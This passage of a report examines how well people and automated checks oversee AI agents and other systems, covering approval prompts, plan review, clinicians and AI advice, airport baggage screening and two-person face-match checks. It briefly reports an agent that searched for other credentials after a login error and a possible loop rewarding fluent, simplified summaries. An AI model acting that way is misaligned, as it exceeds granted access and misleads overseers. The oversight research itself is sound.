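In a second group, an AI model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions and only three of the eleven legitimate ones. Despite this strong screening, participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, and cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement. A third group, which set standing rules in advance, did worse. Its members mostly chose "ask" as the rule, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when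 asked. When a first-level check refers uncertain actions to a person, its benefit is limited by how well that person reviews them. Claude Code's check largely avoids this limit by blocking actions itself.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and that they scrutinise plans more. If that is right, organisations should ask people to review larger units of work.

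Asking a person to approve a plan instead of each action should help, because a plan explains what the agent intends to do and replaces dozens of prompts with one. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a command sometimes doesn't contain the facts needed to judge it. For example, the same command to delete a folder may be sensible if a backup exists and disastrous if it doesn't.

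However, the 39% is also an override rate, so it cannot show that people catch more errors in plans. A plan gives people more to object to than a single step does. If users objected to 3% of steps, with each objection independent of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The whole gap could therefore arise even if people reviewed each step no more carefully.

Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. In Claude Code, a user who wants changes to a plan chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to revise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers often revise plans with the agent this way before it begins. Many rejections are therefore probably about design preferences, not danger. An experimenter could compare catch rates by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for half of the testers and in a single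 approval prompt for the other half.

Even a carefully reviewed plan only covers what the agent expects to do. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials to use, a step no sensible plan would have included. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour. That assumption is risky if approving the plan also removes later prompts. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan switches the session to auto mode, which leaves the automated check to catch departures from the plan. This division of work seems reasonable, since people know best what they want and software doesn't tire of checking commands, but the published figures measure only how well the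 automated check performs.

### Redesigning agents for the people who oversee them

Auto mode addresses poor human review by reducing how much people have to review. Mitchell and her co-authors would rather change the agents so that people can review them properly. They argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise an agent do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to notice its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

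Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may train or evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they do. If tired users approve anything that reads fluently, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next approval even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

They recommend several changes that would make approval more demanding but less frequent. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption an approval rests on when the stakes are high. Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. Organisations could plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Organisations should also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits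 when the output is approved. This is hard to do with coding agents, because the person answering the prompt is usually the one who wants the task finished.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic less than it first appears. They also favour automated checks for matters that need no judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. The hard cases depend on what the user meant, and Anthropic's check tended to fail on these. But the paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test its recommendations on coding agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance.

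Current evidence suggests that adding extra friction to every command is a mistake. It would have to raise the catch rate enormously to match the automated check, and it would give users another reason to turn the prompts off. Extra friction makes more sense for a few consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar shift among major agent platforms, from simple approve-or-reject prompts towards reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions.

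Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organisation and its customers depend on. This is sensible, but high stakes alone don't seem to make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did.

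Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. They may have been more careful people in general. Still, it would take little effort to make approval prompts for high-stakes actions show which systems and data an action will affect and whether anyone can undo it. An organisation could then occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among these prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many its own developers stop.

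## Doctors: forming a judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who review a coding agent should record their own view before they see the agent's. Medicine is a better test of this idea, because a doctor can diagnose a patient by listening to their heart, without any AI, while a developer seldom has an opinion about an agent's next command until it appears. Much also depends on doctors' reviews. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before they take effect.

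Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, automatic thinking. Medicine and aviation used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before anyone applied the idea to AI advice. AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) summarises a trial in which physicians believed a forcing exercise had helped them, although their diagnoses were no more accurate. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs for AI advice with two kinds of explanation. Forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

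### What the order can and cannot change

A doctor who has already seen the AI's answer of "abnormal" may listen for a murmur and find one. Judging first avoids that influence and gives the doctor their own finding to compare with the AI's answer, which makes a disagreement hard to overlook.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer doesn't make a doctor more skilled, though. A doctor who can't recognise the murmur will only record a guess, and has little reason to defend it. Even a skilled doctor has to decide who is right when the two answers differ, usually knowing how accurate the AI is supposed to be. If a doctor working alone classifies 80% of recordings correctly, but gives up one in three of those correct answers when the AI contradicts them, that doctor will stop only about 53% of the AI's errors. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when the AI is right.

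### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether it matters if doctors judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer, and whether they notice a system getting worse. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls "physicians", were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

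All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. But the experimenters had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the experimenters also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the share of errors caught. The group that saw the AI first caught 65% of the errors, while the group that judged first caught 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. However, the result is not good evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and a rough 95% interval for the 12.5-point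 gap runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well.

From the second block onwards, people who judged first did worse with the AI than they had done without it. Their unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so fatigue or harder recordings can't explain the fall. They still grew less confident in those answers, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

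Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%). Judging first made no visible difference here either, as eight people in that group reported the decline, against ten in the other.

The participants also didn't improve on the AI when it was working well. In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time and people using it were right 81% of the time, so they must have overruled more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

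A laboratory test of this kind could overstate or understate how well doctors would spot a failing system in practice. A real system is unlikely to go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to spot. But a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and may later learn how the case turned out. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results.

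### Where judging first did help

A similar experiment with trainee teachers had the opposite result. Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, recruited 240 students at a Chinese university and analysed the answers of 218. For each of 12 short classroom scenarios, the students chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two of the three groups received AI advice, which was misleading in six of the scenarios. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

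When the advice was misleading, people who judged first got 53.5% of answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Judging first also cut complete copying of the bad advice from 47% to 26% of answers. Those who judged first did about as well as the third group, which had no AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no such advantage when 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using only conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first.

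| Task | AI's advice | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | Always wrong | 52% | 65% |
| Teaching scenarios | Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Teaching scenarios | Right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Written medical cases | Usually good | 82% | 85% |

(The first three rows give the share of right answers and the last gives an average score.)

The quality of the advice explains part of the pattern. Judging first helps only by protecting people from the AI's errors, and the AI in the medical cases made few, scoring 87% alone. In Yan's figures, judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was right. Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice were wrong. The 1-point loss may be due to chance, but the true loss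 could also be larger.

The kind of evidence probably helps explain why judging first helped the trainee teachers but not the heart-sound group. Advice quality can't explain it, since half of the advice was wrong in each experiment. A trainee teacher can reread the scenario and find the sentence that contradicts the advice. Someone who hears a faint murmur and then reads "normal" can replay the recording but may be no surer the second time. The doctors also had to weigh the 96% figure against what they heard. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation. Forcing designs can also fail with written cases. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such designs failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

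Telling doctors to stick to their first diagnosis would be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis from an image of the ear before they saw the AI's. When the two disagreed, they switched to the AI's diagnosis 79% of the time, and 96% of the AI diagnoses they accepted were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 32% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. Deferring to a good system is sensible, but doctors need some way to tell when the system has failed, because deferring to it then is harmful.

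### Checking fluent text

A heart sound has two possible labels, so a reviewer can see at once whether the AI's label matches their own. Doctors increasingly review prose as well, including draft replies to patients' messages. A draft can be mostly right but still dangerous because of one sentence or an omission.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

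At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent any one draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least four doctors changed something and still left the error in. Edits are a poor guide to whether a doctor checked the part that mattered, so a hospital that counts them as evidence of careful review will overestimate how carefully its doctors check drafts.

Of the four drafts with errors, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two missed an emergency. In one of those two, the patient had signs of a possible blood clot. In the other, a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, which the draft treated as a stomach bug. Only five doctors caught the missed ketoacidosis. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, points out that omissions are especially hard to find because the reviewer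 has to notice what is absent. Invented facts may be easier to find. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and five of six physicians removed them. This is a single example, and the physician who left them in was the least experienced of the six.

Biro's simulation had no group of doctors replying without drafts, so it can't show how many of these mistakes doctors would have made anyway. The risk may also be lower in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. Doctors who ignore most drafts are less exposed to errors in them, though they also save less time.

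Judging first is harder when the AI's output is text. A doctor who wrote a complete reply before opening the draft would have little use for the draft. Even ordinary editing may take longer than writing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. A quicker version would ask the doctor to read the patient's message and record how urgent it is and what the reply must include before the draft appears. This might have exposed the two missed emergencies, because a doctor who has written "same-day appointment" is likely to notice a draft that recommends rest and fluids. It would not help catch the misspelled drug or the outdated vaccine advice, which software could check against a current list. Biro's team did not test such a step, so a hospital would need to try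 it on drafts with known errors.

### What the reviewer needs

Judging first is only worthwhile if the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the AI, such as the recording, the patient's message or the medical record. The AI's answer must also be independent of the reviewer's. In Everett's trial, the clinicians who judged first passed their answers to the AI along with the case. Its supposedly independent analysis then included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician could easily have mistaken the repeated diagnoses for confirmation. To prevent this, the AI should receive only the case until both answers are on record.

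Other software can supply some of this evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, half saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with its general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Doctors can use a warning about a specific case to decide where to look, which they can't do with a general reminder to be careful. The signal could fail if all the models made the same mistake.

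Reviewers also need enough skill to detect the error without help, which an organisation can measure by giving them cases with known answers and no AI. Senior reviewers need this test too, since *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even very experienced radiologists follow many wrong suggestions. If unaided reviewers do little better than chance, changing when they see the AI's answer will not help, and the cases should go to someone else. Schlicker and colleagues add that regular unaided judgements may help doctors keep their skills.

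Noticing that a system has worsened is a separate task, and one that individual reviewers are badly placed to do. Often their only clue is that the AI disagrees with them more than it used to. If a reviewer is right alone in a share *u* of two-way classifications, the AI is right in a share *a*, and their errors are independent, then

disagreement rate = *u* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *u*) × *a*.

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the AI in 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate and in 44% when it is 60% accurate. Over ten cases, disagreements rise from about three to about four, which nobody would notice, but over 200 cases they rise from 52 to 88, which is far too large an increase to put down to chance. A hospital that pools its reviewers' first answers can therefore detect a decline in the AI's accuracy that each reviewer misses.

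*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends logging the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a right answer becomes wrong and how often a wrong answer becomes right. The log should also show who used the system and with what equipment, because an average over the whole hospital could hide a failure in one clinic. In an experiment described in the same review, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

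A rise in disagreements doesn't show whether the AI or the staff have changed, so somebody must then compare a sample of cases with confirmed diagnoses. If reviewers always see the AI's answer first, their own answers are no longer independent, and disagreements are a much weaker sign that something has changed. This is a reason to have reviewers judge first on a random share of cases, perhaps one in ten, even where it does not make their own decisions more accurate. The extra time appears modest, since clinicians in Everett's trial took about 11.5 minutes per case when they judged first and 10.5 when they did not. Reviewers who become suspicious need a way to report the system as well as the single case, and the report has to reach someone with the authority to switch the system off.

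## Airport X-ray screening: rotation, breaks and planted test items

Airport security officers search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and explosives, which very few bags contain. Reviewing the outputs of a reliable AI system is similar, because the reviewer also has to find a rare problem among many acceptable items. Unlike a screener, who looks for an object in a picture, a reviewer often has to check a claim against other documents. But researchers have studied screeners at work for hours at a time, with a record of what they missed, which is unusual for any kind of review.

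### The 20-minute limit

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The same rule applies to hold baggage, but only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

At a checkpoint, screeners usually spend the 10 minutes working at another position. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, points out that this is harder in remote screening, where officers view the images in a separate room. If each officer can look at images for only 20 minutes in every 30, a post that is always staffed needs one and a half officers. If there is no other work in the remote room, the employer pays for a third of their time without getting any screening. With 40 minutes of screening and a 10-minute break,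 that share would fall to a fifth.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report that an airport security expert attributed the limit to vigilance research, the field that began with Mackworth's clock, rather than to research on baggage images.

### What happens over an hour

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes*, had professional screeners do an hour of simulated baggage screening. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group. The group without breaks reported more distress. Sterchi (2023), in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening*, describes this effect as small but statistically significant. However, one image in eight contained a threat, far more than screeners see at an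 airport.

Airport records suggest that screeners who work quickly catch less as a session goes on. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez of screening sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. When officers examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate for test images fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed steady when they worked more slowly.

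Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an international airport. They randomly divided screeners into two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time, and 19 screened for about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet remote room, and together they examined 436,512 images. Their average catch rates for test images were almost identical, at 85.5% for the longer sessions and 85.7% for the shorter ones.

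Within the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when the workload was high. In the published model, at a workload one standard deviation above average, the rate falls from about 87% fairly early in a session to 81% fairly late (one standard deviation before and after the average time). Only 15% of the images came at a workload this high, so the overall loss was small.

The screeners also got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. At low and average workloads, they did so without missing significantly more threats. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that monotony causes missed threats, because monotony should cause the most misses when few bags arrive. Buser and colleagues prefer an explanation by the psychologist Rubinstein, in which people save effort by deciding faster and raising fewer alarms. If people reviewing AI outputs start spending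 less time per item, that is therefore a reason to check their catch rate, but not proof that they are careless.

The study probably makes long sessions look slightly better than they are, since screeners could stop when they felt tired. The data for later minutes therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt alert. Screeners gave a personal reason, rather than an outside interruption, for ending 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions. Those who answered a survey thought about 32 minutes was the best length and said it became difficult to continue after about 39. Buser and colleagues recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, once studies at other airports and trials at busier, noisier checkpoints have replicated the result.

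This evidence supports setting a time limit based on the pace of work and letting people stop sooner if they need to, but not applying the 20-minute rule in an office where reviewers read ten insurance files an hour.

Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rate as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. By the same model, a screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 77% of test images, and a screener one standard deviation above would catch about 92%. That gap is more than twice the drop in catch rate over a busy session. An employer choosing between shortening sessions and training its weakest reviewers should probably start with the training.

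### Why rested people miss rare threats

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they have just started work. This is partly because rarity changes how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm.

Suppose each bag gives a screener an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions vary, but threats look on average *d* standard deviations more suspicious than harmless bags. The screener stops every bag that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If *p* is the share of bags with a threat, a screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the threshold, measured from the average harmless bag, at

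threshold = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ *d*.

As *p* falls the threshold rises, because more of the suspicious-looking bags turn out to be harmless. With *d* = 2.5, the formula gives these results:

| Bags with a threat | Threats missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 12.5% | 32% | 2% |
| 1% | 72% | 0.1% |

The screener is equally skilled and equally rested in every row. The figures describe an idealised observer who treats both kinds of error as equally bad, whereas real officers know that missing a bomb is much worse than searching a suitcase needlessly. If the screener treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold at 1% prevalence drops back to where it was at 50%.

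Real people don't seem to correct fully for rarity. Buser and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rarer, and *Why stop after 20 minutes* also reports that changing the share of bags with threats shifted screeners' thresholds. The table probably exaggerates the effect because it assumes that impressions of threats vary no more than impressions of harmless bags. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) discuss evidence for a measure without that assumption, under which the same rise in the threshold leads to fewer additional missed threats.

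Rotation can't solve this problem, because the officer who takes over has also spent months looking at harmless bags. At best, it keeps reviewers performing as well as they do at the start of a session. That performance may still be poor, as it was for the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. To do better, an organisation has to make errors easier to see, make reviewers care more about missing them, or change how often reviewers see one.

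### Threat image projection

Airports use threat image projection to change how often screeners see threats. As a test, the X-ray machine selects a passenger's bag at random and adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or other threat to the picture on the screen. The screener doesn't know the threat is fake. At the airport in Buser's field study, screeners had 20 seconds to decide and had to mark the object and say what kind of threat it was.

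Screeners get immediate feedback. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes three messages: one confirms that the screener found a projected threat, one reports that they missed it, and one appears when they raise an alarm but the machine has projected nothing. In the last case the suspicion may be real, so someone has to look in the bag. The system records each response, so the employer can calculate a catch rate for each screener. At Buser's airport, staff also rescreened every bag with a projected threat for security reasons.

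In that study, about one image in 45 contained a projected threat, so a screener saw roughly three in a 20-minute session. These projected threats also gave screeners regular feedback, which real threats rarely provide.

Judging an individual takes many test items. Screeners in the long-session group saw an average of 287 projected threats each. At a catch rate of 85.5%, that gives each screener's result a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. With 20 items, the margin would be about 15 points, far too wide to distinguish a typical reviewer from a good one. A small organisation should therefore pool its reviewers' results, or wait several months before comparing individuals.

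A projected threat may contain visual flaws that a real one would not, and screeners who learn to recognise these flaws will have a catch rate that overstates their ability to find real weapons. Researchers at CASRA published an evaluation of these "artifact effects" in 2025, along with strategies for reducing them. Seeded AI outputs could have similar flaws, such as a customer with no previous correspondence or a file created at midnight. An organisation can test for this by asking a few reviewers to guess which items are seeded. If they do much better than chance, the organisation needs more realistic ones.

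Seeded items also change what reviewers expect. This is partly the intention, but the measured catch rate then applies to a queue that contains seeded items. An organisation that seeds errors for a month, measures a catch rate of 80% and then stops seeding shouldn't assume that reviewers will still catch 80%. Reviewers might also start treating every obvious error as a test and take a real one less seriously. Requiring the same response to every suspected error, and revealing that an item was a test only afterwards, should reduce this risk.

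More frequent threats should also cause more false alarms. In the idealised table, raising the share of threats from 1% to 12.5% cuts misses from 72% to 32%, but raises needless searches from about 1 to 21 per 1,000 harmless bags. That is worthwhile for an airport, but might not be for a company whose reviewers hold up correct payments to customers. Buser's airport data can't show how many false alarms projection caused, because they record how many bags the screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless.

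For AI review, the software must also prevent seeded errors from taking effect when a reviewer approves them. Otherwise, a seeded refusal letter could reach a customer. Airport screening doesn't have this problem because the fictional gun is only an image on the screen.

### Two readers who tire on different cases

If reviewers do get worse during a session, a scheme with two reviewers can easily compensate by having them work in opposite orders. In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40. If both read a batch in the same order, they may both be tired by the time they reach the last women's mammograms. If one starts from the other end, each woman should have at least one fairly fresh reader.

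Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). The screening software randomly assigned each batch to be read by the two readers in either the same order or opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
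| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Before the trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had estimated from three years of routine records at eight centres that the change might detect five more cancers per 10,000 women. The trial's 95% interval runs from two fewer to four more, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

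The idea failed because there was no visible decline to correct. Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the 40th case. Like the airport screeners, readers raised fewer alarms as they went on, but here the alarms they dropped seem to have been mostly false. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and cancers that both readers missed would have been found only later.

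At 30 of the trial's centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden a benefit from reversing the order, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who reads for three hours without stopping. Reversing the order also made no difference in batches that both readers examined later in the working day, although the trial did not record what breaks they took.

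The trial's participants were trained specialists doing familiar work, so employers shouldn't assume that all reviewers can sustain their performance for half an hour. But the trial is a good reason to check for a decline before paying to prevent one. An organisation can place seeded items at random positions in a session and compare the catch rates early and late in the session.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

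Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is mentally tiring and makes later decisions worse. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which concerns watching for rare events. The best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole boards, in which prisoners were more likely to be granted parole early in the day or after a food break. Critics mainly argue that the study overestimated the effect.

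Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) have since looked for similar patterns in records of 2 million visits to Israeli military clinics, in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of visits in the hour starting at 8 a.m. and 8.0% in the hour starting at 4 p.m., while referrals to emergency departments rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. They attribute these trends to decision fatigue, but they found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescriptions or spinal X-rays, which they had chosen because earlier research suggested that fatigue affects them.

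Comparisons by time of day can mislead because different patients may come at different times. For example, a soldier who wants the day off has a reason to see the doctor in the morning. A trend is also easy to explain after seeing it. Gutman and colleagues treat refusing sick leave as the less demanding choice, but if the trend had gone the other way, someone could have argued that tired doctors grant leave to avoid a dispute.

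Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care, and published their predictions and methods before they had access to the main data. Their best comparison used the hours after lunch, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for about six and a half hours and had taken 26 calls on average, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for just over half an hour and had taken four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients in close to random order.

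If fatigue mattered, the morning nurses should have given higher urgency ratings, to be on the safe side, or chosen their own most common rating more often. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. Their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, which could be due to chance. The differences between calls before and after breaks were small and opposite to what fatigue would predict. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely under the model with no fatigue effect than under the model with one.

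In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this difference more likely reflects who calls in the evening, when other clinics are closed, than decision fatigue. Earlier researchers could have mistaken a similar difference for fatigue.

Their study was limited because it measured whether nurses' ratings changed, not whether the ratings were correct. Tired nurses might have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also used software that guides them through each call, which may have protected them. The ten clinicians interviewed for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* described noticing decision fatigue during their shifts.

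The Swedish result is better evidence than the trends by time of day, because its design comes much closer to an experiment. Managers have good reasons to schedule breaks, including reviewers' wellbeing, but they shouldn't assume that an approval given at 4 p.m. is worse than one given at 9 a.m. If their own logs show such a trend, they should check whether the cases changed too, ideally by assigning cases at random.

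### Four kinds of rotation

"Rotating reviewers" can mean several different things, and the evidence for one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

| What changes | Example | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A screener leaves the X-ray screen for another position | Breaks from the screen reduce distress; shorter sessions may prevent misses when work is fast |
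| The person | A fresh reviewer takes over the queue | Indirect: skill varies more than alertness |
| The type of case | A reviewer switches from claims to letters | Indirect: mammogram readers seem to benefit from a run of similar cases |
| The pair | Two people who check the same cases change partners | Little: the English trial changed the reading order, not the partners |

Rotation between tasks has the most support, and it takes little time from useful work where reviewers have other useful tasks to do. The new task should be a real change, since a reviewer who moves from one screen of AI outputs to another has not had a break in the sense of the EU rule.

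Rotation can reduce detection if the fresh person is less skilled. By the estimates from Buser's field study, an excellent screener late in a busy session may still catch more than an average one who has just started. Rotation also gives each person less practice when it spreads the same work across more people. English mammogram readers must read at least 5,000 cases a year. A typical centre in the trial handled about 25,500 women a year, or 51,000 readings, which is enough for ten readers at that minimum. With twenty readers, each would get only about half the required practice. Rotation can also make patterns harder to spot. Someone who has worked on a queue all morning may notice that the AI system keeps citing the same out-of-date policy, which a newcomer would have seen only once. A short handover note would preserve some of this knowledge.

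Switching between types of case might relieve boredom, but mammogram readers seem to settle into a batch, and switching interrupts this. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the researchers on the English trial thought batches of up to 60 cases would probably help. For AI review, a sensible compromise would be to group similar outputs into blocks of about half an hour and change the task between blocks. An organisation should try this on its own queue first, because findings from mammogram reading may not apply to reading letters.

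The reason to change partners is that two people who always work together may adopt the same habits and then agree on the same mistakes. This is hard to detect. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study, could not compare all its pairs of readers because some had read too few cases together. A centre with eight readers has 28 possible pairs. If it screens 25,500 women a year and divides them equally, each pair reads about 900 and detects about eight cancers, too few to tell a good pair from a bad one. Seeded cases would give a clearer answer and could show managers which errors both partners miss. Changing partners will not help much if all the reviewers had the same training and tend to miss the same things.

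## Face identification: requiring two people to confirm a match

From December 2027, EU law will require two people to confirm certain face matches before anybody acts on them. The second confirmation gives much less protection than it seems to if the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and the law gives little guidance on how to prevent that.

### What the law requires

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other physical traits with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives several examples, including a search for a suspected burglar whose face appears on a private security camera and a broadcaster's search for public figures in its archive. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they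 claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. It also does not cover a camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium gate, because the fans have to step in front of it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's developer must build in measures that ensure this, or specify them for the organisation to carry out.

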